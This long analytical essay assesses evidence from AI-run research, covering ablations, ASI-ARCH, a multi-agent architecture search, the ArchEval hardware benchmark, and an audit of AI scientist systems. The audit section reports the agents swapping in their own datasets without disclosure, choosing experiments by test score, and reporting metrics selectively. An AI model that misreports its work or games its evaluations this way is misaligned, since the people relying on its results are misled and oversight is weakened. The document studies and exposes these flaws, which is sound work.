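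*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search can work well without reliably identifying which edits produced the gain. The study used automated searches to edit programs for agents in robots and simulated environments, including programs that navigate buildings by following instructions. Zhou and colleagues then added each surviving edit separately to the baseline and tested it on episodes that had not been used in the search. One search had kept three edits to a navigation program called MapGPT.

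| Added to the baseline | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Tolerance for small errors in elevation | +5.2 points |
| Decision rules | −0.2 |
| History tags | −3.6 |
| All three | +6.6 |

One edit accounts for most of the gain, and another makes the program worse when added alone. The search had found a better program without distinguishing the two, although it had detailed logs of every episode. In another program, the search kept a three-way vote that lowered the success rate on new episodes by 7 points.

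The three separate effects also total only 1.4 points, well short of 6.6. Judging by the reported variation, the difference of 5.2 points has a standard error of about 2.8, so it may be noise. Alternatively, the history tags may help once the other edits are in place. Removing the tags from the full program would test this more directly than adding them to the baseline.

### Leave-one-out pruning in the aerospace agent

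Each way of testing a change holds something different in place.

| Comparison | What else the design contains |
|---|---|
| Search log | every change accepted earlier |
| Adding to the baseline | nothing |
| DAGLoop | the declared prerequisites |
| Leave-one-out | every other change in the final design |

Jain and Linares run leave-one-out tests in their spacecraft-control agent, after measuring seed noise and rerunning the best designs on new seeds. They return one edited setting to its default, keep the rest, and train again. If the result gets worse by at least one standard deviation of seed noise, they keep the edit. Otherwise they run a second seed and average the two. They drop the edit if the average change is less than half a standard deviation, or if reverting it helped.

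On the rendezvous task, in which a spacecraft has to reach a target, the five necessary edits were changes to the number of expert demonstrations, the training time, the learning rate, and the network's width and depth. The four edits that seemed to have no effect were changes to the batch size, weight decay, gradient clipping and activation function. Reverting all four together increased the average final distance from the target from 0.101 to 0.192 meters. Jain and Linares conclude that these four settings matter only in combination.

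A simpler explanation is that the threshold for seed noise is too loose to detect the effect of each edit. It comes from the baseline, whose results vary by 0.26 meters between seeds. Half of that is 0.13 meters, so removing an edit could more than double the final policy's error and still count as having no effect. Even the joint loss of 0.091 meters would have counted as no effect under this rule. Four independent contributions of about 0.023 meters each would produce the same total without any interaction. The final policy varies by only 0.007 meters between seeds, so a threshold based on its own spread would detect much smaller effects from the removals.

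The same issue affects the docking task, which adds a forbidden zone around the target. Only the number of demonstrations and the training time counted as necessary. The learning rate had also seemed necessary until Jain and Linares measured the noise again with ten seeds. A lower score is better on this task, and the final policy averages 0.38, while half a standard deviation of baseline noise is 0.78. An edit could therefore change the score by a factor of three and still appear to have no effect. Jain and Linares also tested the recipe with only the two necessary edits, and it met the target score of 0.7 and stayed out of the zone on every seed they tried. This supports the claim that the other edits aren't needed to meet the target, but not the claim that they have no effect.

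Pruning also covers only what the agent changed. The agent kept a safety filter on throughout the docking search, so pruning did not cover the filter. In the random search that Jain and Linares ran for comparison, every design without the filter entered the forbidden zone.

### What one-at-a-time tests miss and what full testing costs

Leave-one-out gives misleading results in two situations. If two parts can substitute for each other, removing either one barely reduces the gain, so both look unnecessary. The feedforward layers in Safdar and Saadeldin's image model are close to an example of this. Removing either of two parts that work only together eliminates the gain, so each appears to account for all of it.

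An experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF is a classic case of the second kind. Engineers varied the heat treatment of a bearing and the fit of its outer ring. The standard bearing had a relative life of 18. One change alone raised this to 21 and the other to 23, but both together raised it to 106. Adding each change separately to the standard bearing gives gains of 3 and 5. Removing each separately from the best bearing gives losses of 83 and 85, which add up to 168, although the whole improvement was only 88.

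The complete solution is a full factorial design, which runs every combination of the k changes and so takes 2^k configurations. Two changes need four runs, three of which are already in the invented log. The nine edits in the rendezvous recipe would need 512 runs before any repeats, whereas the whole search took 57 experiments.

A fractional design runs a chosen subset of the possible combinations. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one to test four aids for an agent that writes input files for scientific simulators: a document search, a sheet of reminders, a tool for checking files, and a gate that stopped the agent from finishing with an invalid file. They ran eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that each aid was present in four and absent in four. The estimate of each aid's average effect therefore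 uses all eight results. If the noise is the same in every configuration, the standard error of this estimate is half that of a comparison between two single configurations.

The document search lowered the score by 0.037, about four standard errors, and the other three aids made no clear difference on those tasks. Using only this subset saves runs, but the interaction between any two aids cannot be separated from the interaction between the other two. If the document search and the gate helped only as a pair, the eight runs could show that some pair interacts, but not which one.

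Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman's post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the arithmetic for a balanced experiment with two factors, where the estimate of the interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of an average effect. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times the data. The multiple falls to four if the two are equally large, and to one if the interaction is twice as large. Extreme cases like the bearing therefore take little data to detect, but detecting a slight dependence of D on C could take more data than the rest of the search.

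Full testing during the search is rarely worth the effort, but a log that stores the complete code of every candidate, including discarded ones, makes later testing possible. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a log for 121 searches and 10,672 programs, which also records each program's parent, score and the means to run it again. The researchers used it to test explanations after the searches had ended. In one test on mathematical problems, they took programs from the middle of a search and tuned only the numerical constants, with 24 evaluations each. The tuned program matched or beat the search's final best score in 13 of 15 cases. In most of those searches, therefore, the final score is no evidence that the later structural edits were needed, whatever reasons the agent gave for them.

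### Why a passed ablation is not yet a mechanism

Suppose someone fills the gap in the invented log, repeats all four designs with enough seeds, and finds that D's change adds 1.3 points with or without C's. That would establish a component effect for this model, dataset and training budget. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that even a clean ablation does not show that a component would help on another benchmark. The result also would not show whether D's gate filters out noise or merely enlarges the model.

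Ho and colleagues found that the useful component changes with the simulator. Document search lowered scores on the first simulator, but on a molecular simulator it was one of the two aids that produced the gain. They suggest that the difference depends on the agent's typical errors, so the gate should help where the agent tends to leave out whole files or sections, and reminders and document search should help where the files are complete but contain wrong values. They proposed this after seeing results from all three simulators, so testing it requires a fourth.

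DAGLoop's property checks go further than an ordinary ablation because they test an intermediate link in the explanation. Passing a check shows that a representation has the property in question, but not that the objective works because of that property. Testing that would require disrupting the property, leaving the rest of the code unchanged, and seeing whether the objective's gain disappears.

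The elevation edit in the study by Zhou and colleagues has better support than most. A second search independently found a similar edit with a different implementation, which added 5.7 points by itself. The two versions share a tolerance for elevation errors, so this is a plausible cause of the gain, although the second version also changed how the program describes directions. On two real robots, the second version raised the number of successful episodes from 18 to 24 out of 48, a difference that chance could easily produce. A sharper test would add elevation errors of different sizes to the simulator. If tolerance for these errors is the cause, the gain should vanish when there are none and grow as they grow, at least until they exceed what the edit tolerates.

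## ASI-ARCH and ArchEval: when a winning design is a new mechanism

In July 2025, researchers in Shanghai published *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which reported that an AI system called ASI-ARCH had discovered 106 state-of-the-art designs for language models. The title refers to AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, partly with moves that experts had not expected. The researchers have since revised the paper and renamed it *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Both versions contain far more evidence about how well the designs score than about why they work.

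### How ASI-ARCH searches

Ordinary attention in a language model compares each token with every earlier one, which is expensive for long texts. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it at every token. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a human design whose memory is a matrix S. For each token, DeltaNet computes a key k, which works as an address, and a value v, the content to store there. It reads what the memory already holds at that address and writes a correction:

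S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here β sets the size of the correction.

An agent proposes each candidate after receiving one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, four others for reference, and notes retrieved from a collection of about 100 papers. It writes a motivation and the code together. A language model compares the motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. The system then trains the candidate, sends any crash to a debugging agent, and stops runs that take more than twice as long as DeltaNet. An analyzing agent compares the results with those of the candidate's parent and siblings, and the proposing agent uses its conclusions in later proposals.

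Xu and colleagues write that this comparison approximates an ablation study "without requiring additional controlled runs". That is true only when the related designs differ in a single component and their scores differ by more than the noise.

The system ranks candidates by a combined score:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's score]

The function σ compresses large improvements so that no single metric dominates. The judge is a language model that rates complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. After about 900 experiments, further gains in the first two terms barely changed the fitness, so the judge's score had more influence on it. That score rose steadily, which Xu and colleagues cite as evidence that the search was moving toward more principled designs. But because the search selects for the score, it would also rise if the designs were only becoming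 more appealing to the judge.

### What changed between versions

The search is the same in both versions, but the later stages differ. ASI-ARCH trained 1,773 candidates with about 20 million parameters each on a billion tokens of text, and tested them on 500 questions per benchmark. Of the candidates, 1,350 beat DeltaNet.

| | Original version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates trained again at 340M parameters | about 400 | about 150 |
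| Designs called state of the art | 106 | 105 |
| Size of the five finalists | 340M | 1.3B |
| Accuracy benchmarks in the final test | 8 | 14 |
| Best design's lead over DeltaNet | 1.97 points | 0.97 points |
| Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet | 1.30 points | 0.34 points |

Mamba2 is a leading human-designed architecture. With fewer retrained candidates, the apparent success rate at that stage rises from about one in four to seven in ten. In both versions, "state of the art" refers to a controlled comparison at 340 million parameters after a billion tokens of training, which is a short run for a model of that size.

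The current version has better evidence. It adds larger models, six benchmarks that the search never used, and tests of the discovered ideas in other families of models. It also reports two shorter reruns of the whole search with a different language model. Their best scores were 2.52 and 2.43, and the areas under their progress curves differed by 0.45%. This suggests that the search makes similar progress each time, but it doesn't show that any particular design would keep its rank if it were retrained.

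Only some of the wording is more cautious. The title no longer mentions AlphaGo, but the current text still describes a "paradigm shift" from automated optimization to automated innovation.

### How large the gains are

The current abstract says that the best architecture improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does. The ratio is correct, since the gains are 0.97 and 0.34 points, but Mamba2's gain is very small. Scores on QA4MRE, one of the 14 benchmarks, move in steps of 0.83 points, which implies 120 questions. Six different answers on that benchmark would change the overall average by 0.36 points, more than Mamba2's gain. In the original comparison at 340 million parameters, the ratio was about 1.5.

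The best finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.25 on the six new ones. Across all five finalists, the average gains were 0.77 and 0.29. Xu and colleagues conclude that the improvement is not due to overfitting to the search benchmarks. The new benchmarks may be less sensitive to such changes, but the winner's curse also predicts a drop of this size.

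BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, affects these averages disproportionately. About 62% of its answers are yes, so a model can gain or lose several points by changing how readily it answers yes. In the original version, BoolQ accounted for 1.04 of the best design's 1.97-point lead. It contributes only 0.11 points to FusionGatedFIRNet's lead at 1.3 billion parameters. Another finalist, AdaMultiPathGateNet, fell below Mamba2 at that size, and its BoolQ score accounts for the whole deficit.

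Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, gives stronger evidence because it averages over many tokens. On the WikiText benchmark, FusionGatedFIRNet has a perplexity of 15.77, against 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2. All five finalists beat all three human designs on this measure, though one did so by only 0.01. The best design probably predicts text better than DeltaNet.

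Model size may explain some of the improvement. According to the original version, most of the designs had 400 to 600 million parameters, while DeltaNet's nominal size was 340 million. Xu and colleagues removed designs with too many parameters before the larger tests, but they did not compare the designs' speed. Each design also has a single score, with no estimate of seed noise.

Scores on the first filter seem to have predicted scores on the second only weakly. The original version lists about a hundred successful designs with scores at both sizes. Those that led Gated DeltaNet, another human design, by at least two points at 20 million parameters led it by an average of about 1.2 points at 340 million. Those that trailed it or led by less than 0.2 points at 20 million led it by an average of about 1.4 points at 340 million. The list includes only designs that passed the second test, which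 can hide a relationship between the scores. But noise would also produce this pattern. With 500 questions per benchmark, the sampling error of a seven-benchmark average is about 0.8 points.

SpectralContextMixer should not be on the list. The original version says that only designs better than DeltaNet on both training loss and test score advanced, but at 20 million parameters SpectralContextMixer had a higher training loss (5.15, compared with 4.57 for DeltaNet) and a slightly lower test score. Either the design passed the filter by mistake or the table is wrong. The table also labels the higher loss as an improvement.

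### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues also asked a language model whether each component of each design came from human papers (which they call cognition), analysis of earlier experiments (experience), or the system's own invention (originality).

| Designs | Papers | Earlier experiments | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 105 or 106 best | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| All others | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |

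In the original version, they concluded that this "proves" an AI cannot produce breakthroughs merely by reusing past successes. The data do not support that, because papers are still the largest source for the best designs, and the system's original ideas make up a smaller share of the sources for those designs than for the rest.

The labels give the probable source of each idea, not its effect on the score. The judge has no access to what the designing model learned in training, so it could label an idea from an obscure paper as original. An idea that appears in both the notes and the experiment history could also be put in either category. The search produced about 5,000 labeled components, roughly 300 of them from the best designs. The 7-point difference in the share attributed to earlier experiments would be a little over two standard errors if the components were independent, but they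 are not, because related designs inherit components from the same ancestors.

A better test would remove the experiment history from some searches and the papers from others, then compare the results. The original version left such tests of the system's parts to future work because each search required so many resources.

### ASI-Evolve and the sixteen researchers

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system, built later by many of the same people, that applies a similar loop to training data and training algorithms. Better data selection raised the average benchmark score by 3.96 points. A new training algorithm gained up to 11.67 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, which is about three and a half of its 30 questions. These results widen the range of problems but add no new evidence about architecture. The paper's architecture section reports the same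 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and 0.97-point gain as the ASI-ARCH paper, so the two papers' architecture results come from one search and are not independent successes.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) is a more useful comparison. The study ran sixteen agents on the same language model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave each a different scientific background through a profile of about 2,000 words on a field such as Bayesian filtering or computer memory. A scheduler chose which agent would propose the next experiment, favoring those with recent successes but still giving the others some turns.

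Each proposal had to state a hypothesis, an expected benefit and a result that would count against it. Two reviewers checked each proposal without knowing who wrote it, and a separate agent wrote the code. The team had 80 attempts and completed 63 evaluations of models with about 150 million parameters.

Unlike ASI-ARCH, the study gave every candidate the same estimated amount of computation, so a design that needed more computation per token had to train on less text. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), trained for 6,452 steps and the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), for 6,453, so extra computation does not explain CFDN's gains.

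CFDN adds a vector c to the memory matrix. In simplified form, the model predicts the value stored at a key as

Sk + c,

where c is the same for every key. When the prediction is wrong, CFDN corrects the vector first, and then changes the matrix to fit the remaining error.

| GDN2 → CFDN | 150M, during search | 150M, full test | 1.3B, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 14.32 → 13.99 | 34.93 → 33.84 | 16.05 → 15.74 |
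| Common-sense accuracy | 44.48 → 44.63 | 43.60 → 43.29 | 52.65 → 54.53 |
| Retrieval accuracy | 28.91 → 50.00 | 25.79 → 29.76 | 66.86 → 67.29 |

(The search measured perplexity per token, and the full tests measured it per word.)

Retrieval means finding a fact hidden in a long text. To save time, the search gave the model the first token of the answer and checked whether it could predict each remaining token from the correct earlier ones. The full test required the model to write the whole answer. On the simplest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98.4% during the search and 1.0% in the full test, while GDN2 scored 25.0% and 19.2%. CFDN apparently learned to continue an answer when given the first token but could rarely produce that token itself.

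The search ranked designs by the average of their normalized gains in all three categories. Retrieval accounts for about three-quarters of CFDN's total, as estimated from the published scores. The search therefore chose CFDN largely on a retrieval measure that exaggerated what it could do, although CFDN still had the best average on the full retrieval test.

The larger models strengthen the case for CFDN. Its perplexity advantage over GDN2 persisted, though it shrank from about 3% to 2%. It also scored higher on all eight common-sense benchmarks, although BoolQ again accounted for much of the gain (0.81 of 1.88 points). Liu and colleagues scaled up only one of the team's designs, so the winner's curse from choosing among candidates does not inflate the 1.3-billion-parameter result. Seed noise could still inflate it, because they list a single training seed (3407) for each size.

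### What a lineage adds

Liu and colleagues traced CFDN to contributions from four of the agents. The first, a specialist in linear attention, added the vector to GDN2's matrix, following an idea from a recent paper. Another let the model learn the origin from which it measures addresses, which made the vector's meaning adjustable. A specialist in adaptive filtering then rescaled the corrections.

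The next revision updated the matrix before the vector. It predicted text better but did worse on common-sense and retrieval tasks. A specialist in predictive representations took this as a sign that the wrong part of the memory was absorbing the error first, and reversed the order to produce CFDN.

A log that recorded only successes would omit the regressed candidate that prompted the winning change. It would also omit the most informative comparison in the search history, which is between two designs that seem to differ mainly in the order of their updates. Retraining both with several seeds would show whether the order matters.

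The rest of the lineage is weaker evidence. Each agent named one main precursor for its proposal, but Liu and colleagues caution that these links do not prove that knowledge passed from one agent to another. Only 9 of the 41 candidates that could be compared with a parent improved on it. In a second search that gave all agents equal turns, 15 of 46 did, although that search's best design scored lower. The lineage shows how the agents reached a design, but many of the steps may have been unnecessary.

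The claim that the team's organization helped needs the same caution. The full team's best score was 1.04, compared with 0.54 without scientific backgrounds, 0.56 without private memories and 0.76 with equal turns. Liu and colleagues ran each arrangement once and compared the highest of 60 or more noisy scores, so they can't separate the effect of the arrangement from luck.

### ArchEval's test of originality

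*ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 20 tasks for agents that design computer hardware. One task, for example, is to write the rule that decides which data a processor discards from its fast memory. Simulators measure each design against an established baseline. The agents run in three settings: with repeated feedback from the simulator, with the simulator's code but no ready-made test procedure, and with no simulator at all.

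Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with the Codex coding tool, and tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B with a simpler tool. Each agent tried each task once in each setting.

ArchEval records every session, including the agent's actions, file changes and simulator results, and assesses the record after the session ends. To judge originality, it checks whether the submission matches the agent's stated reasons, whether it copies the starter files or exploits the scoring system, and whether it proposes a substantive design or only trivial parameter changes. It also distinguishes recombining known mechanisms from proposing a substantive new one.

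The novelty audit reportedly found one new mechanism in 72 code submissions, and that mechanism made performance worse. A single case can't show whether new mechanisms usually hurt performance. Even if the submissions were independent, one in 72 would be compatible with a true rate of new mechanisms anywhere from near zero to about 7%.

Any such count depends heavily on what the judge considers new. A judge who describes designs broadly ("it uses a gate") will find almost nothing new, while one who hasn't read the relevant literature will mistake known mechanisms for new ones. The agents' stated reasoning was available for GPT-5.5 and Gemma but not for the two Gemini models, so the evidence about originality differs between agents. A comparison with human engineers would also help, since most of their solutions to the same tasks would probably use known mechanisms too. All four models are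 older than the one in the sixteen-researcher study.

The prediction results are easier to interpret. An agent that understands why its design works should be able to estimate the design's performance. Without a simulator, the agents' predictions had median errors of 81% to 99%. GPT-5.5 wrote a working performance model for 18 of the 20 tasks, but these models ranked its own candidate designs only slightly better than chance. Across all four agents, 56 of 80 submissions without simulator feedback ran correctly and met the constraints. For 19 of those 56, the agent predicted an improvement but the simulator measured a loss.

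With feedback, the same agents found large improvements using familiar techniques. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to speed up communication among eight chips connected in a ring. It first tried an algorithm with fewer steps, but this took 64,772 cycles, compared with 15,775 for the original. It then returned to the original algorithm, split the data into smaller pieces, and sent several at a time, which reduced the total to 10,188 cycles. This 35% improvement was useful but did not involve a new mechanism.

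### What would support a mechanism claim

In GPT-5.5's explanation, the algorithm with fewer steps failed because of long-distance traffic around the ring. This is a claim about mechanism, and anyone with the simulator could easily test it. If the explanation is right, the algorithm should do much better on a network in which every pair of chips has a direct link.

Stating the prediction first matters because almost any result can be given a plausible explanation afterward. If the algorithm had won, the agent could have credited its smaller number of steps. The proposals in the sixteen-researcher study name an unfavorable result in advance, which gives readers something to check. The prediction also has to be specific, because "perplexity will fall" would also be true if the design worked for some other reason.

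FusionGatedFIRNet, the best ASI-ARCH design at 1.3 billion parameters, sends information along parallel paths for nearby and distant words. Similar designs divide a fixed budget among the paths, so strengthening one weakens the others. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path an independent gate, and Xu and colleagues wrote in the original version that this breaks the "zero-sum" trade-off. An intervention to test this explanation would change only the proposed cause, for example by rescaling the gates so that they always add up to one. If the design then performed just as well, the explanation would be wrong. The published scores are not enough to test it, because the design also includes an adjustable memory span for each attention head.

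The explanation for CFDN is that information shared by all keys should have priority over information specific to one key. To test this, an experimenter could subtract the average from the stored values, which would leave little shared information. If the explanation is right, most of the benefit of updating the vector first should then disappear.

A mechanism should also work on tasks and at sizes that played no part in its discovery. Some of Safdar and Saadeldin's training settings helped on one dataset and hurt on another, so testing on one dataset is not enough. The strongest evidence of this kind for ASI-ARCH is that Xu and colleagues report consistent gains from adding its ideas to three other model families, Mamba2, GLA and HGRN2. This suggests that at least some of the ideas are more than local revisions of DeltaNet. But extra parameters or computation would also help in every family,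 so a convincing transfer test has to hold both constant.

### Results that need no search log

A mathematical construction can be a discovery without any of this evidence. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to set 120 records in mathematics over a few days. Most were geometric packings. In one, the agent had to fit 34 regular pentagons of side length 1 into the smallest possible triangle. It shortened the triangle's sides by 0.0445%, from about 12.9814 to 12.9756.

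Épi accepts a new arrangement x if

V(x) = 1 and b − f(x) ≥ δ.

V(x) = 1 means a program has confirmed that the pentagons fit without overlapping. Here f(x) is the size of the triangle, b is the previous record, and δ is a minimum improvement set before the search. This is a keep-if-better rule, but the score has no seed noise, so the winner's curse doesn't apply. If an agent tries a million arrangements and keeps the best one, the measured size of its triangle is still correct, within a numerical tolerance that is also fixed in advance.

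Some of the other results are proofs of a limit. The Cohn–Elkies method gives upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill a space. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether the best possible bound from this method equals the true maximum density. In dimensions 10 and 11, they found numbers U and L such that

true maximum ≤ U < L ≤ best Cohn–Elkies bound,

which proves that the two differ. Readers can check the certificate for L with exact arithmetic, however many attempts failed before it.

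The search history still matters for other claims. Épi keeps abandoned branches along with the reasons for abandoning them, which would help someone study whether its memory or its backtracking led to the records, since the records alone don't show this. Calling a result a record is also correct only if Huang and colleagues found the best earlier result, and they used references available on September 16, 2026. A slightly tighter packing of pentagons may be correct without revealing any general principle.

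### When recombination is a discovery

Most of the successful neural designs in these studies use familiar parts. In the original ASI-ARCH paper, the best designs relied more on a core set of established components, such as gates and convolutions, while the other designs used a wider variety of unusual components. Xu and colleagues compared this to how human scientists work, and the comparison is fair. Gated DeltaNet, one of the human designs that ASI-ARCH had to beat, combines DeltaNet's corrections with gates that control forgetting. Both ideas already existed, but researchers treat the combination as an advance and use it as a standard baseline.

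Combining known parts can also produce new knowledge. In SKF's bearing experiment, the discovery was the interaction between two ordinary changes. An audit that checked only whether each change was new would have missed it.

The claim should then be about the combination, and it needs evidence that the parts work better together than their separate effects would suggest. Most of the ASI-ARCH designs lack that evidence because nobody has tested the parts separately and together under the same conditions. CFDN is closer to having it. Its matrix came from GDN2 and its vector followed a published idea, but judging by the agents' log, the order in which the model updates them seems to affect what it can retrieve. If repeated runs confirm this, it would be a finding about how the two kinds of memory interact.

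## Finding flaws in AI-run research: the paper compared with the logs

CFDN scored much higher on retrieval during its search than in the full test, and readers know this because the study published both sets of scores. Often readers get only the final paper. When an AI system runs the whole project and also writes the paper, nobody may have seen how the research was done. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems for four methodological flaws, then measured how well an auditor could find the flaws with and without the logs.

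The two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, are open-source programs that use language models to plan a project, write code, run experiments and write a paper. Agent Laboratory works through these stages in order. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones. In 2025 one of its papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

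### An invented task

The systems had to write a program that decides whether a sequence of colored shapes satisfies a hidden rule. Because Luo and colleagues invented this task, they could grade the datasets by difficulty, create two equally valid metrics, and set the highest score that an honest method could reach. If they had used a well-known task, the language models may have learned in training which of its datasets are easy and what scores to expect. Flaws would also have been harder to tell from reasonable choices. For example, when predicting numbers, there may be good reasons to average either the absolute errors or the squared errors.

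The first flaw was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system received a list of 20 datasets with a reference accuracy for each, and had to select four. The researchers collected 1,000 plans from each system, then another 1,000 with the reference accuracies removed from the list.

Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 of the first 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered. Without the reference accuracies, the figure was 80%. It was therefore mostly selecting datasets by their position on the list, not by how easy they were.

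The AI Scientist v2 named its datasets in only 350 plans. In those, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it had no reference accuracies. Only the accuracies differed between the two conditions, so they probably caused the shift. It is less clear why they did. Choosing easy datasets would raise the accuracy in the paper but not the improvement over the reference, because a high reference accuracy leaves little room to beat it. The systems were also instructed to explain how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to inviting an easy choice.

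### Substituted data, not leaked data

The second flaw was data leakage, in which a model learns from the test data. To detect it, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so the limit for an honest method is

highest expected accuracy = 1 − share of flipped labels,

or 80% and 70%. A score well above the limit suggests that the model has seen the test labels.

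Each system did 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of them, once by 0.3 points and three times with a perfect score. Agent Laboratory exceeded it once, with 71% against a limit of 70%. The code showed that the systems had instead replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or with new data of their own. New data would not contain the flipped labels, which could explain the perfect scores. In another run, Agent Laboratory made its own data to save time and scored 66%, so the score alone would not have revealed the substitution.

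Agent Laboratory's papers disclosed neither substitution, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes omitted them too. Even the weakest of the four claims, that a candidate got a certain score, does not hold for such a paper, because the score came from a different dataset than the one the task specified.

Luo and colleagues found no leakage as they had defined it, but some summaries say that they found some. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the work, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems look at test data. The talk's written summary says that they "peek at test data during training". Luo and colleagues' results don't support that. Kasirzadeh may have meant leakage in a broader sense, since both systems used test scores to choose between experiments.

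The leakage test also misses any leak that doesn't push a score above the limit. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs ended with an accuracy below 55%, close to guessing. A method that weak could learn from some of the test labels and still score far below 70%.

### Metrics chosen by their order on the page

The third flaw was reporting whichever metric looks better. One of the invented metrics gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes:

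shape-weighted accuracy = Σ(shapes in each correctly classified sequence) / Σ(shapes in every sequence)

Shape-weighted and color-weighted accuracy work the same way, except that one uses shapes and the other uses colors. The researchers flipped 30% of the test labels, either among sequences with all four shapes or among those with all four colors. When they flipped labels among the four-shape sequences, a simple classifier got a shape-weighted accuracy of 68.0% and a color-weighted accuracy of 71.5%. When they flipped labels among the four-color sequences, it got 66.6% and 61.6%, respectively.

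Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended on their order in the instructions, not on which figure would make its results look better. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which label noise had lowered it more. When they listed the color metric first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. Across both systems, 25 runs reported only one metric. It was always the shape metric, although the color metric would have looked better in 12 of those runs.

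Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse, and these numbers are consistent with that. But The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs. It used others instead, such as training loss or measures it had invented, so its results could not be compared with the reference values.

### Selection after the fact

The fourth flaw was selection after the fact, and there is strong evidence that both systems did it. Researchers are supposed to choose between versions of a model by validation score and hold out the test set. Choosing by test score instead inflates the reported score, because the highest score is usually partly luck (the winner's curse).

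The researchers collected 20 research projects for each system, with a log of every experiment. From each log they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set in which they changed only the test scores, reversing their order so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score.

Each system has a component that evaluates experiments and selects which one to develop or report. It chose from both versions of each set ten times per project, giving 200 choices per version. If test scores didn't affect its choices, they would be about the same for both versions.

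| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

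The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked experiment from the original sets, but it chose that experiment about half the time once the experiment had the best test score. To shift the percentages this much, the new test scores must have changed at least 35% of Agent Laboratory's choices and about 61% of The AI Scientist's. The 200 choices came from only 20 projects, so the paper's significance tests overstate the certainty somewhat, but the differences are very large.

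The AI Scientist's selector compares all five experiments at once, while Agent Laboratory's scores each one separately, from 0 to 1. Comparing the test scores side by side may give them more influence on the selection, though nobody tested this.

The AI Scientist v2 preferred the lowest-ranked experiment, which had the worst validation score and the best test score. That mismatch should look just as suspicious as the reverse. This weakens one possible defense of the systems, that a careful researcher would also distrust an experiment with the best validation score and the worst test score because the mismatch suggests a bug or overfitting.

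The experiment doesn't measure how much this habit inflates real results. Reversed scores are an extreme case, and when validation and test scores agree, choosing by either gives the same winner. In an ordinary project, the damage would come from close calls, where a lucky test score can decide the winner. Developers could prevent this by withholding test results from the selector. Otherwise, readers of the paper see one experiment with one test score and can't tell that the score helped select it.

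### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues then built an automated auditor from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, 800 in all. Some flaws were too rare in the systems' own work, so they planted them. To create a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the log to match.

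The auditor received a list of rules for one flaw and had to classify the project as having that flaw or not. In one condition it received the task description and the paper, and in the other it also received the logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
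| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost no help. The F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of accusations that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75 with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of the study, published in the journal PNAS in 2026, with accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5%.

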